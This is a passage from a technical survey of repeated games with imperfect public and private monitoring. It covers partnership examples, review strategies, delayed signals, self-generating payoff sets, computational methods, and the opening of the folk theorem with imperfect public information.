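The limit comes from her temptation to choose Up whatever the coin shows. Against Left, Up gives her 4 and Down only 2, so she would always choose Up if it didn't affect her future payoffs. She is willing to follow the coin only if choosing Up lowers her future payoffs by 2. Since she chooses Up half the time, she loses 1 per period on average, and her payoff falls from 3 to 2. Put differently, she must be willing to choose Down in every period in which her opponent might choose Left, and a player who chooses Down gets at most 2.

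She can get 2 if, each time she plays Up, a public random draw ends the arrangement with probability (1−δ)/δ, which is 11% at δ = 0.9. Once it ends, she plays Down and her opponents play Right forever, which gives her 0.

Here the loss arises even though everyone observes every action. Long-run players can usually cooperate without randomizing, because the threat of later punishment keeps them to a fixed plan. Newcomers don't respond to such threats, so the long-run player has to make Left their best choice today, and in this game she must toss a coin to do that. Fudenberg and colleagues consider this inefficiency "more endemic" than the partnership's, since it doesn't result from having too few signals or from treating players alike. Like the partnership's, it vanishes without discounting. If the long-run player cares only about her long-run average payoff, good and bad luck with the coin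 even out, and she can get 3 again.

### Strategies that remember one's own actions

The bound of 3.33 applies only to public strategies. *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (Kandori and Obara, 2006) shows that players who also condition their play on their own past actions can sometimes do better than in any PPE.

The *Supplement to "Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited"* (Kandori and Obara, 2006) works through an extreme case that makes the idea easiest to see. Two players face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −6. One of the public signals, Y, occurs with probability 1/3 when both defect and never occurs when exactly one does. It may also occur when both cooperate.

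A public strategy can't use Y well. It has to prescribe the same response to Y whether both players cooperated or both defected, so punishing after Y would also punish pairs who had done nothing wrong. The private strategy avoids this:

1. Each player usually cooperates but defects in secret with a small probability s.
2. A player who cooperated ignores Y.
3. A player who defected and then sees Y defects forever.

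A defector who sees Y knows that the other player defected too, because Y never follows a lone defection. The other player reaches the same conclusion, and both start the punishment at the same time. A cooperator who sees Y likewise knows that the other player cooperated, and no one is ever punished because of a false alarm.

The occasional defections serve as random inspections. If the players always cooperated, nobody would be in a position to catch a cheat, since only a player who has just defected reacts to Y. The inspections must be frequent enough to make defection unattractive, and each one costs the players something. The probability s therefore solves

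(1−δ)(1 + 5s) = δ × s × (1/3) × (1 − 7s).

The left side is the gain from defecting today. The right side is the probability that both players defect and Y occurs, multiplied by the value of continued cooperation. That value is 1 − 7s because each player gets 1 when the other cooperates and −6 when the other inspects.

The equation has a solution only if δ is at least about 0.991. At δ = 0.995, the players defect in 1.9% of periods and each gets a payoff of 0.87. At δ = 0.999, they defect in 0.3% of periods and each gets 0.98. In this game, s falls to zero and the payoff approaches full efficiency as δ approaches 1.

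*Private Strategy and Efficiency* studies a version of the Radner, Myerson and Maskin partnership with a limited number of effort levels. It constructs an equilibrium in which both partners use the same private strategy and get more than in the best symmetric PPE. The paper raises this against the original example, and it is a serious objection to reading the counterexamples as limits on cooperation in general. In an earlier version of their article, Kandori and Obara (2003) also report gains in games where the folk theorem already holds, so private strategies can help even when signals are plentiful.

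The construction doesn't restore efficiency in every partnership. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that it depends on how informative a bad signal is to a partner who has just shirked. Shirking must raise the chance of a bad signal by a larger factor when the other partner shirks than when he works. In the running example, the factor is at most 2.5 when the other partner shirks and exactly 4 when he works, so a partner who shirked to inspect the other would learn less from a bad signal than if he had worked.

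The comparison reverses if one partner's effort is nearly enough by itself. Suppose the good signal has probability 0.9 when both work, 0.8 when one does and 0.2 when neither does. Shirking doubles the chance of a bad signal, from 0.1 to 0.2, if the other partner works, but quadruples it, from 0.2 to 0.8, if the other partner shirks. The second worker adds much less than the first, which economists call decreasing returns. KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, lists a 2015 conference presentation by Katsunori Ohta on *Repeated Partnerships with Decreasing Returns*, then an unfinished paper.

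In the running example, the ceiling of 3.33 applies to every PPE. It also applies to every sequential equilibrium without randomization, since each such equilibrium has the same outcomes as some PPE. When Kobayashi and colleagues wrote in 2008, it was still unknown whether partners whose efforts reinforce each other could exceed their ceiling with some other private strategy.

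## Reviewing conduct in blocks and discarding the record

Partners who respond to one signal at a time have to punish on weak evidence. In the running example, a bad signal is only four times as likely when one of them shirks. Counting signals over a long block gives much stronger evidence. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, used this idea to construct an equilibrium for a relationship in which only one side's conduct is hidden.

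### A quota of successes

A principal hires an agent, whose effort determines the probability that a task succeeds. The principal sees the result but not the effort. The agent dislikes risk and the principal doesn't mind it, so both would prefer a fixed wage combined with an agreed effort. But in a single period, an agent on a fixed wage makes no effort. He works only if his pay depends on success, which exposes him to bad luck.

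In the repeated game, Radner's principal pays the fixed wage and holds reviews. Let *a* be the probability of success when the agent works as agreed.

1. For R periods the principal pays the wage, whatever the results.
2. The principal then counts the successes. The agent passes if there are at least Ra − B, where B is a margin for bad luck.
3. If he passes, a new block begins with the count at zero.
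4. If he fails, both sides play the inefficient one-period equilibrium for M periods. Then a new block begins, also from zero.

An honest agent's count typically strays from its expected value by an amount that grows with the square root of R. Radner makes the margin grow faster than that, but more slowly than R itself. Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how often a random quantity lands far from its mean, then puts the chance that an honest agent fails at no more than Ra(1−a)/B², which shrinks to zero as blocks lengthen. The table uses a = 0.9 and B = 0.3 × R^0.75:

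| Length of block | Expected successes | Margin | Margin as share of block | Chance of a false alarm, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9.5 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 300 | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 9,487 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Chebyshev's limit is crude. For the block of 100 periods, the true chance of a false alarm is about 0.2%.

A longer block also lets the agent gain more by slacking throughout, so Radner lengthens the penalty in proportion to the block. This reduces payoffs only slightly, because an honest agent fails so rarely that the share of time spent in penalties approaches zero as blocks get longer.

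Radner proves that the two sides can get as close as they like to any efficient pair of payoffs that both prefer to the one-period equilibrium. The blocks must be long enough, and the two sides must be patient enough, given that length, to care about the review at the end. If they don't discount at all, progressively longer reviews achieve full efficiency.

### What the agent gains by slacking

The agent sees his results as they come in, so once he has met his quota, he has no reason to work until the next block. In a block of 10,000 periods the quota is 8,700, so an agent who works as agreed reaches it after about 9,670 periods and can stop working for the last 330. An agent who has fallen too far behind to reach the quota also stops working. Radner suggests giving the agent a share of any successes above the quota and making the penalty longer the further he falls short, but leaves open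 whether these changes would produce the best possible equilibrium at a given discount factor.

When the agent coasts, the principal is tempted to stop paying him before the block ends. The agent deters this by threatening to play the one-period equilibrium for the rest of the block and for a number of periods after it. The threat works because the agent can see what the principal pays.

The prospect of time off also keeps the agent working. On a fixed wage, a success today benefits him only by bringing him closer to the quota, which saves him effort later. The principal loses what that later effort would have produced. After a failure, the agent has to catch up and the principal gets the extra work. Most of the incentive therefore comes from transferring value between the agent and the principal. They destroy value only when the agent fails a review.

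Two partners with hidden effort can't copy this arrangement. If a run of good signals earned them both time off, both would shirk and each would get 0 instead of 2, so the time off wouldn't reward them. As long as they see each signal when it occurs and use public strategies, the sum of their payoffs can't exceed 3.33, however they tally the signals.

Radner's argument also requires luck to be independent across periods. It would not hold in general if the agent learned something at the start that mattered in every later period, such as that the task was permanently harder than the principal believed.

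### Keeping the signals sealed

The partners can exceed the payoff ceiling if neither sees the signals until the block ends. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separates the effect of a shorter reporting lag from the effect of greater patience. The two are equivalent when monitoring is perfect, but when it is noisy, a shorter lag can make cooperation harder.

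In the running example, suppose the signals stay sealed for T periods. The partners' incomes must stay sealed too, since an income of 3 or −7 would reveal the signal. The partners then open all T results. If every signal was bad, they punish. Otherwise they start a new block with a clean record.

Let D be the total loss that a punishment imposes on each partner, measured in units of today's payoff. Leave aside discounting within the block for the moment. A partner who shirks once gains 1 and raises the chance of T bad signals from (1−p)^T to (1−q)(1−p)^(T−1). The increase is (1−p)^(T−1)(p−q), so the smallest penalty that deters him is

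D = 1 / ((1−p)^(T−1)(p−q)).

Honest partners suffer this penalty with probability (1−p)^T. Multiplying the two gives the expected cost of false alarms per block:

(1−p)^T × D = (1−p)/(p−q).

When the partners see signals immediately, they bear this loss, 0.33 in the example, in every period. With blocks of T periods, they bear it only once per block, so the loss per period falls to (1−p)/(T(p−q)). With discounting, the T in this formula becomes 1 + δ + … + δ^(T−1), which is close to T for patient partners.

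A partner might still shirk several times in the same block. Each time, he multiplies the chance of punishment by four but adds only 1 to his gain. For T = 3, where D is 333:

| Periods of shirking | Gain | Chance that all three signals are bad | Added expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6% | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4% | 21 |

A penalty just large enough to deter a player from shirking in one period is therefore more than enough to deter him from shirking in two or three. The timing within the block makes little difference, though the first period is the most tempting because the gain comes soonest and the penalty is the same whichever period he chooses.

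### The price in patience

Three bad signals in a row are so rare that the penalty for them must be enormous. The worst the partners can do is to end cooperation forever, which costs each of them roughly the average payoff divided by 1−δ. For T = 3, this has to reach 333, so 1−δ must be below roughly 0.006. Each additional period in the block multiplies the required penalty by ten:

| Length of block T | Average payoff of patient partners | Penalty needed | Lowest discount factor |
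|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 33 | 0.950 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 333 | 0.9944 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 3,333 | 0.9994 |

At T = 10 the payoff would be 1.97, but the penalty would have to exceed three billion times the gain from shirking once. The payoff does approach full efficiency in the limit, but most of the practical improvement comes from the first few periods of delay.

The partners can be less patient if they punish whenever at least two of the three signals are bad. They then need a discount factor of only about 0.923, and each gets about 1.81. Two bad signals are weaker evidence of shirking than three, but they occur often enough that a penalty of about 19 deters it.

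### Why open signals spoil the rule

The rule of punishing only when all T signals in a block are bad fails if the partners see each signal as it arrives. The first signal is good nine times in ten. When it is, both partners know that the block can't end in punishment, so they shirk for the rest of it.

The third period of a three-period block shows the effect of sealing the signals. If the first two signals were bad, shirking raises the chance of a penalty of 333 by 0.3, which adds 100 to the partner's expected penalty. If either was good, shirking adds nothing. When the signals are sealed, he doesn't know which case he is in. The first case has a probability of only 1%, so shirking adds 1 to his expected penalty, exactly enough to deter him. If he could see the signals, shirking would add 100 one time in a hundred, far more than needed, and nothing would deter him the rest of the time.

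The partners discard the record at the end of the block in both versions, so the gain comes from the delay and not from the reset alone.

Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, found the same benefit when signals arrive one by one. In their model, a firm sells to a stream of customers, and the quality of each product becomes public after a lag that may be random. In the best equilibrium without randomized effort, a patient firm's loss equals the loss without any lag divided by 1 + E, where E is the expected discounted wait until the first signal of any kind arrives.

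Suppose that low effort makes bad quality four times as likely and gives the firm a one-time gain equal to its normal profit. Without a lag, the firm loses a third of its profit to false alarms. If every signal arrives one period late, a very patient firm loses about 17%. If half of the signals arrive immediately and the other half arrive two periods late, the average lag is the same, but the firm loses 19% because the first news tends to arrive sooner. Unpredictable delays therefore help the firm less than regular ones. Obara and Bhaskar report that Kobayashi and Ohta proved the sealed-block equilibrium optimal for each block length when players are patient enough.

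### Players who report what they saw

This kind of delay requires someone to withhold the results. Under private monitoring, the players can do this themselves, because nobody knows what a player has observed until he reports it.

Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, study cartels like Stigler's, in which each firm sees only its own sales. They construct equilibria in which firms voluntarily report their observations, and prove folk theorems for this setting. The reports give the firms a common record to act on. Kandori and Matsushima take this as theoretical support for the conventional view that communication helps firms collude.

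Honest reporting needs incentives too, because a firm won't report bad news if the resulting punishment also hurts that firm. Obara (2005), in *Folk Theorem with Communication*, explains one solution, in which the players shift future payoffs between two of them according to what the others report. Neither of the two can then gain by lying, but the method requires at least three players.

Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, adds a delay in which players store their observations for a whole block and then reveal them together. Like sealed signals, this reduces the payoffs lost to deterrence. With three or more players, it yields a folk theorem for payoffs above those of a stage-game equilibrium. For two players, Compte shows the weaker result that they can almost always get close to an efficient outcome.

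Delayed reports work only if players can't guess how their own reviews are going, so Compte assumes that their signals are essentially independent. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2012) illustrates the problem with a player whose daily signal is good with probability 0.6 if the other player cooperates and 0.3 if he defects. Over a year, the player would expect about 219 good signals from constant cooperation and about 110 from constant defection, so the two are easy to tell apart. But if the players' signals are correlated, the other player may be able to infer from his own signals partway through the year that he has already passed, and he can then defect safely.

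Obara's remedy is to combine everyone's reports into a mark for each period. Under his rule, honest players have the same chance of a bad mark whatever they observe, so they can't learn about their scores from their own observations. Shirking or lying raises the chance of a bad mark. The rule requires each player's signals to be related to the other players' signals in a suitable way, but it works in some games with only two players.

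Sugaya's theorem has weaker conditions. If the players can exchange messages, it is enough that, for each player, some other player's signal statistically distinguishes between that player's actions. The theorem also covers public signals, and the running example meets its conditions. Very patient partners who can communicate can therefore get close to 2 each, well above the 1.67 that public strategies allow. Sugaya likewise attributes the inefficiency in Radner, Myerson and Maskin's partnership game to the restriction to public strategies.

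### Statistical tests and approximate equilibrium

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) applies modern statistical tests to a different monitoring problem. The players agree to choose actions at random with certain probabilities. Everyone sees the actions but not the probabilities each player actually uses, as with the long-run player's coin toss.

In one version, the players keep the whole record. Each time a player acts, the others divide how often he has chosen that action so far by how often he was supposed to choose it. They multiply these ratios together, and if the product passes a threshold, they punish forever. They can set the threshold so that the chance of ever punishing an honest player stays below any chosen level, such as 5%. But they are guaranteed to detect only cheats who use the same wrong probabilities in every period. The strategies also form only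 an approximate Nash equilibrium and are not subgame perfect, because a player with a long clean record could cheat for some time before the new evidence outweighed the old.

The other version divides play into batches. At the end of each batch, the players compare the frequencies of actions with the agreed probabilities. They punish forever if the gap is too large, and otherwise discard the record. Since good conduct in earlier batches cannot offset later deviations, this version works against every kind of deviation and is approximately subgame perfect after all but a small fraction of histories. However, each new record brings a new risk of a false alarm, so honest players are certain to trigger permanent punishment eventually. With suitable batches, this happens late enough to have little effect on their discounted payoffs.

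The players see one another's actions during the batch, so a player can tell when he could cheat without being punished. The result holds anyway because Capitaine and colleagues require only that no player can raise his average payoff by more than a small amount ε. For a very patient player, a batch is such a small part of the future that cheating through the rest of it gains him less than ε. This is a weak standard when δ is near 1. In the partnership game, one period of shirking adds only 1−δ to a partner's average payoff, so strategies can form an approximate equilibrium even if a partner would gain by shirking once. Radner's agent also slacks off, but his slacking is part of an exact equilibrium.

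Unlike the two partners, the players in these tests also know who took each action, so the results don't change the upper bound on the partnership's payoffs. Capitaine and colleagues describe their result as covering every individually rational payoff, but their theorems cover only payoffs at least as high as those of the stage-game equilibrium used as the punishment.

The guarantees for batches apply only to extremely patient players. For two players with two actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives batches of about 1.1 million periods and requires 1−δ to be below about six billionths. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so shorter batches might also work.

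## How equilibrium payoffs are built from continuation payoffs

Each strategy so far needed its own check that nobody gains by cheating. In their 1986 study of cartels, Abreu and colleagues found a way to do all such checks at once, by reducing the repeated game to a family of one-period games. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) developed the method in general form in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*. The method works because a partner deciding whether to work today cares about future play only through the continuation payoff that follows each signal.

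### Today's payoff and tomorrow's promises

Take any set W of payoff vectors and think of its members as promises about average payoffs from tomorrow on. A rule w picks one promise w(y) from W for each signal y. Let π(y|a) be the probability of signal y when the players choose the action profile a. The rule and the action profile together deliver a payoff vector v if they meet two conditions for every player i:

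- **Promise keeping:** vᵢ = (1−δ)uᵢ(a) + δ Σ π(y|a)wᵢ(y), where the sum runs over all signals.
- **Incentives:** vᵢ ≥ (1−δ)uᵢ(a′) + δ Σ π(y|a′)wᵢ(y) for every profile a′ in which only player i's action differs from a.

The incentive condition makes the profile a a Nash equilibrium of a one-period game whose payoffs include the promised continuation payoffs. If some rule satisfies this condition, a is enforceable on W. A payoff vector that meets both conditions is decomposable on W, and B(δ,W) is the set of all such vectors. If the players have a public lottery, B(δ,W) also includes every mixture of these vectors.

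A set W is self-generating if it lies inside B(δ,W), so that the players can keep every promise in W using only promises from W. Any bounded set with this property consists entirely of PPE payoffs. Wolitzky proves this by constructing the strategies:

1. Choose a payoff v in W. Some action profile and some promises from W deliver it. The players take those actions today.
2. The signal selects one of the promises. Since that promise is also in W, some action profile and further promises deliver it. The players take those actions tomorrow.
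3. Repeating this step gives an action for every sequence of signals.

The strategies give payoff v because the promised continuation payoff after t periods has weight δᵗ, which shrinks to zero as t grows. They are also an equilibrium. The incentive condition ensures that no player can gain by deviating once, and with discounting and bounded payoffs, this implies that no player can gain by deviating more than once.

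The set has to be bounded because otherwise the players could keep promising larger future payoffs and never receive them. At δ = 0.9, two partners who always shirk could each be assigned a payoff of 1 by promising themselves 1.11 in the next period, 1.23 in the one after and 194 after fifty periods. Each promise would be consistent with the next, but neither partner would ever receive anything.

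Conversely, after the first signal of a PPE, the players are again in a PPE, so each continuation payoff is itself a PPE payoff. The set of all PPE payoffs, E(δ), is therefore self-generating, and it is the largest bounded self-generating set because it contains all the others. It also contains its boundary, so a best equilibrium exists. The argument that limited symmetric strategies to 1.67 began from such an equilibrium.

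### A check by hand

In the running example, let W contain the equal payoffs (v, v) with v between 0 and 1.67. At δ = 0.9, its two ends pass the test as follows:

| Promise to keep | Actions today | Promise after a good signal | Promise after a bad signal | Payoff from complying | Payoff from deviating once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both shirk | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 1.67 | Both work | 1.67 | 1.30 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

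For the upper end, complying yields 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 1.667 + 0.1 × 1.296) = 1.667. Shirking yields the same, 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 1.667 + 0.4 × 1.296) = 1.667. A public lottery between the two ends gives every payoff in between, including the promised 1.30. The interval is therefore self-generating, so every payoff in it is an equilibrium payoff.

At this discount factor, the partners don't need the lottery. They can keep any promise v up to 1.5 by shirking today and promising v/0.9 for tomorrow. They can keep any promise from 0.5 to 1.67 by working today, then promising (v − 0.5)/0.9 after a bad signal and 0.37 more than that after a good one. The two ranges overlap and together cover the interval, as they do at any δ of at least 0.75.

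Without the lottery, however, the partners have to keep track of the continuation payoff each has been promised. After a bad signal at the start, this payoff is 1.30. If they shirk for a period, it rises to 1.44, and after another period of shirking to 1.60. They can then work again, but the promised payoffs are slightly lower than at the start, at 1.59 after a good signal and 1.22 after a bad one.

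### Restarting the best equilibrium or beginning the worst

An extreme point of a set is a point that doesn't lie between two others in the set, such as the end of an interval or the corner of a polygon. Players with a public lottery can replace any promise in the interior of E(δ) with a lottery over extreme points that has the same average. This changes neither their payoffs nor their incentives, so they never need intermediate promises. Economists call this the bang-bang result.

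It is most useful for symmetric equilibria, where the continuation payoffs lie on a line and have only two extreme points. At the end of every period, players then either restart the best equilibrium or begin the worst, as in tolerant grim trigger.

In a symmetric cartel, the worst equilibrium may not be permanent. In Pearce's account in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)*, each of the cartel's two outputs has its own range of prices. The firms produce the collusive output while the price stays in its range, then switch to the punishment output until the price leaves the second range. They need to know only the latest price and the current regime to choose their next output.

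If the punishment output is higher than a firm would choose on its own, each firm is tempted to produce too little during a price war, which would raise the price. The test used during collusion therefore has to be reversed. A low price is evidence of compliance and has to raise the chance that collusion resumes.

Among symmetric equilibria, firms lose nothing by resetting play after every period. Green and Porter's trigger-price strategy uses price wars of fixed length, so firms have to count how many periods have passed, but the bang-bang result makes this count unnecessary.

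Without a lottery, the result still holds when signals and payoffs are continuous, because the players can use fine differences in the signal instead. For example, two firms might decide whether to forgive based on a distant decimal place of the market price. With only a few discrete signals and no lottery, the players may need to promise intermediate continuation payoffs, as the running account showed.

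*Bang-bang rewards* (2010) quotes a 1992 text in which Pearce describes a stronger version, where the best equilibria must use extreme points because harsh punishments can be reserved for the most informative signals. A lottery is not enough to guarantee this version, which fails when signals are discrete. For example, the two partners also get 1.67 by drawing lots between two and three periods of shirking, without ever beginning the worst equilibrium.

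When players' payoffs can differ, the set of promises is a region with many possible corners. The bang-bang result then narrows the search without showing what the equilibrium looks like. Abreu and Sannikov (2014), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring*, work out a case with two firms that see each other's output. Each chooses low, medium or high, and firm 1's profit comes first:

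| | Firm 2: Low | Firm 2: Medium | Firm 2: High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: Low** | 16, 9 | 3, 13 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm 1: Medium** | 21, 1 | 10, 4 | −1, 0 |
| **Firm 1: High** | 9, 0 | 5, −4 | −5, −15 |

In the one-period equilibrium, both firms produce medium output. At δ = 0.3, the set of equilibrium payoffs is a hexagon, and efficient play has to move among three arrangements, in which both firms produce little, firm 1 produces more, or firm 2 produces more. After a period that favours firm 2, for example, a lottery determines whether both firms restrict output next or firm 1 produces more. A single reset state is not enough, because the firms must keep track of which one is due a better period.

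### More patience and better signals

With public randomization, an equilibrium payoff remains an equilibrium payoff when the players become more patient. Suppose they can achieve v in equilibrium at some discount factor δ. If δ rises, they can take the same actions today but, with a certain probability, ignore the signal and use v as the continuation payoff. The signal then affects continuation payoffs less often, which offsets the greater weight the players put on the future. When δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, they should ignore the signal with probability 10/11.

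The argument requires the set of continuation payoffs to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and a public lottery guarantees this. Without the lottery, the result can fail. *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games* (Yamamoto, 2010) gives an example in which the set of equilibrium payoffs is not convex at any discount factor, however high, and the set of payoffs from pure strategies doesn't always grow as the discount factor rises.

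*Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring* (Van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame, 2013) studies users of a resource who do best when only one of them has access at a time. It identifies self-generating sets made up entirely of efficient payoffs, even though the users see only two signals. This is possible because the user with access already has what he wants most and isn't tempted to deviate. After a bad signal, some of the others' future access can go to him, so the punishment destroys no value. With two users, there is a discount factor beyond which more patience adds no efficient payoffs.

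Monotonicity also applies to payoffs, not to particular strategies. If the two partners keep forgiving 78% of bad signals when δ rises to 0.99, they are still in equilibrium, but each gets only 0.63 instead of 1.67. *Blackwell equilibria in repeated games* (2022) studies which strategies remain optimal at every discount factor above some threshold. With noisy public signals and no public lottery, players in such a PPE can generally randomize only when they play an equilibrium of the stage game.

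More precise signals have a similar effect to more patience. In *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Kandori (1992) compares signals using a standard from the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is less informative than another if someone could produce it by randomly scrambling the other, without knowing what the players did. Kandori proved that the set of payoffs from pure-strategy equilibria expands when the signal improves in this sense, provided the set is convex.

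Suppose a careless clerk reports one in ten of the partnership's good signals as bad. The probability of a good report falls from 0.9 to 0.81 if both partners work and from 0.6 to 0.54 if one shirks. Their best symmetric payoff falls from 1.67 to 1.30, and they need a discount factor of 0.74 instead of 0.67. Partners with accurate reports could reproduce the clerk's errors by using a lottery to treat one good signal in ten as bad, so they can't do worse. *Information in Repeated Games* (2010) applies Kandori's theorem to Green and Porter's cartel, where less erratic demand would make the price a better signal of output.

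Kandori's theorem compares signals that players see at the end of each period, while sealing signals for several periods changes when players see them. The theorem is therefore consistent with the gains from sealing. Fong and Li (2009), in *Information and Intertemporal Signal Garbling in Relational Contract*, study the two questions separately for a principal and an agent. They confirm that more informative signals help within a period, but find that bundling signals over several periods and then revealing them all is harmful, unlike in the partnership. Kandori's theorem doesn't extend to private monitoring. Kamada and Kominers (2010), in *Information can wreck cooperation*, give an example in which the set of payoffs shrinks when players learn more about their opponents' sources of information.

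### Computing the set

The operator B also gives a way to calculate E(δ). The calculation starts with all feasible payoffs and keeps only those the players can deliver using feasible promises. It then repeats the test with the smaller set. Each round can only remove payoffs, and the sets shrink towards E(δ).

For symmetric play in the running example, the first set is the interval from 0 to 2. At δ = 0.9, if the highest promised continuation payoff is M, the highest payoff that can be delivered is 0.167 + 0.9M. The upper end of the interval falls from 2 to 1.97, then to 1.94, and reaches 1.668 after fifty rounds. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the limit. At δ = 0.99 each round would remove only a hundredth, so the calculation takes more rounds when players are more patient.

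At δ = 0.65, just below the threshold for cooperation, the upper end of the interval falls to 1.88, 1.81 and 1.76 in the first three rounds. Deterring shirking requires a bad signal to reduce a partner's continuation payoff by 1.79, so after the third round the partners can no longer threaten a large enough loss. They can't sustain working, and the interval then shrinks to zero. Stopping after two rounds would have led to the wrong conclusion that cooperation was possible.

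Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin (2003), in *Computing Supergame Equilibria*, approximate the set of equilibrium payoffs from outside and inside, for games where players see each other's actions. Their program encloses the set in a polygon with a fixed number of sides, then repeatedly shrinks the polygon by calculating how far the next set extends in each direction. When the polygon has nearly stopped shrinking, they reduce it by another 2 or 3% and test whether the smaller polygon is self-generating. If it is, every payoff inside it is an equilibrium payoff.

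Abreu and Sannikov show that this second test can fail even when the polygon is accurate. In one of their games, the true set is a narrow triangle, and a copy reduced by 2% doesn't generate itself in a single round. They propose applying the operator repeatedly to the smaller set. If the result eventually contains that smaller set, every set produced along the way consists of equilibrium payoffs.

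They also make the calculation much faster for two players. At each corner of the equilibrium set, either the players repeat one action profile forever or at least one of them is indifferent to deviating. The set therefore has at most three corners per action profile, or twelve in a game where each player has two actions. For a duopoly with 225 action profiles, their program took 0.34 seconds and the program by Judd and colleagues took nearly seven minutes, though the two were written in different programming languages. With more than two players, there may be no such limit. *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov, 2020) gives an example with infinitely many corners.

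Noise makes the calculation harder because players need a separate promised continuation payoff for each signal. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (Karabegovic, 2024) uses the partnership's payoff table with a much noisier signal, which is good with probability 2/3 if both work, 1/2 if one does and 1/4 if neither does. At δ = 0.9, the exact calculation took about 64 hours to complete 17 rounds. A version that smooths away minor corners of the payoff set finished in about ten minutes but was less accurate. At δ = 0.8 or below, the only equilibrium is mutual shirking. With this signal, partners who always act alike can't get more than zero at any discount factor, so they can gain from greater patience only by acting differently, for instance by taking turns to work.

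Karabegovic also adds noise to Abreu and Sannikov's duopoly. Instead of each other's output, the firms see one of four signals, which roughly indicates what each firm produced. At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the computed set of equilibrium payoffs fills almost the whole region of feasible and individually rational payoffs. At δ = 0.5, it contains only the payoffs of the one-period equilibrium, 10 and 4. When the firms can see each other's output, δ = 0.4 is enough to sustain payoffs of 16 and 9, the highest joint profit in the game.

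## The folk theorem: when signals show who deviated

The signals in Karabegovic's duopoly roughly indicate what each firm produced, whereas the partners' project is equally likely to fail whichever partner shirked. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved that signals like the duopoly's are enough for a folk theorem. Their central condition is that no deviation by one player may produce the same signal probabilities as a deviation by another.

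### Two kinds of failure

Suppose that each partner is in charge of one part of the project, and that both can see which part broke when it fails. The bad signal then splits into b1, where partner 1's part broke, and b2, where partner 2's did. Either part can break through bad luck, and neglect of one part puts some strain on the other:

| | b1 | b2 | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
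| Only partner 1 shirks | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Only partner 2 shirks | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Both shirk | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The total chance of failure is still 10% if both partners work and 40% if one shirks. But b1 is now six times as likely when partner 1 shirks as when both work, and only twice as likely when partner 2 shirks.

Partners who always act alike gain nothing from the extra detail in the signals. The losses that follow b1 and b2 must add up to at least 6.67 for each partner to deter both from deviating. Each signal occurs 5% of the time when both work, so each partner still loses 0.33 per period and gets 1.67.

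They do better if the partner whose part broke compensates the other. Let the transfer be 5, in units of today's payoff. Partner 1 gains 1 today by shirking. He also raises the chance of b1 by 0.25, which costs him 1.25 in expected payments, and the chance of b2 by 0.05, which brings him 0.25 in expected receipts. The net cost is 1, just enough to deter him, and the same holds for partner 2. If both work, each pays as often as he receives, so the transfers cost neither of them anything on average. The transfers also leave the partners' total unchanged after every signal, because one receives what the other pays.

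The simplest transfer is cash, which Wolitzky uses to introduce the idea in a similar game. Suppose the partners can see each other's payments and both shirk forever if either refuses to pay. A partner who refuses saves 5 but loses 2δ/(1−δ) in future payoffs, so both partners pay, and each gets exactly 2, whenever δ is at least 5/7 (about 0.71).

Without cash, the partners have to make the transfer through future play, which is inefficient. If the accused partner works while the other shirks, the accused gives up 3 per period and the other gains only 1.

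### Settling at once or keeping a balance

The partners could settle every accusation immediately. After b1, partner 1 works alone for a while, and then both start again with a clean record. Let v be the average payoff at the start. Each period of settlement costs partner 1 an amount v + 1 and brings partner 2 an amount 3 − v, so partner 2 gains ρ = (3−v)/(v+1) for every unit that partner 1 loses. If an accusation costs the accused x in total, deterrence requires

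0.25x − 0.05ρx = 1,

and the payoff at the start is

v = 2 − 0.05(1−ρ)x.

These equations give v = 1.87, with x = 4.34 and settlements that last about a period and a half on average. The accused partner also needs a reason to work during the settlement. Patient partners can provide one by lengthening the settlement after another b1 and shortening it after a good signal, without changing its average length.

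This reset recovers more than half of what symmetric punishments lose. Partners who keep a running balance can recover nearly all of it. When b1 occurs, they record a debt of about 5 from partner 1 to partner 2, and both keep working. The next accusation is equally likely to be against partner 2, and then the two cancel. The debtor has to work alone for a time only when the balance has drifted far in one direction. More patient partners can let the balance grow larger before they act on it, so they less often incur the loss from having one partner work alone, and their average payoff rises towards 2.

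They can't reach exactly 2 without cash, because both would have to work in every period regardless of the signals, and then nothing would deter shirking.

A bad signal in such an equilibrium shifts future payoffs from one player to another, and their total hardly falls. In the best symmetric equilibria, players could restart after every period without lowering their payoffs, but here each period has to start from the current division of future payoffs, and play need not return to any fixed state.

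### The conditions of the theorem

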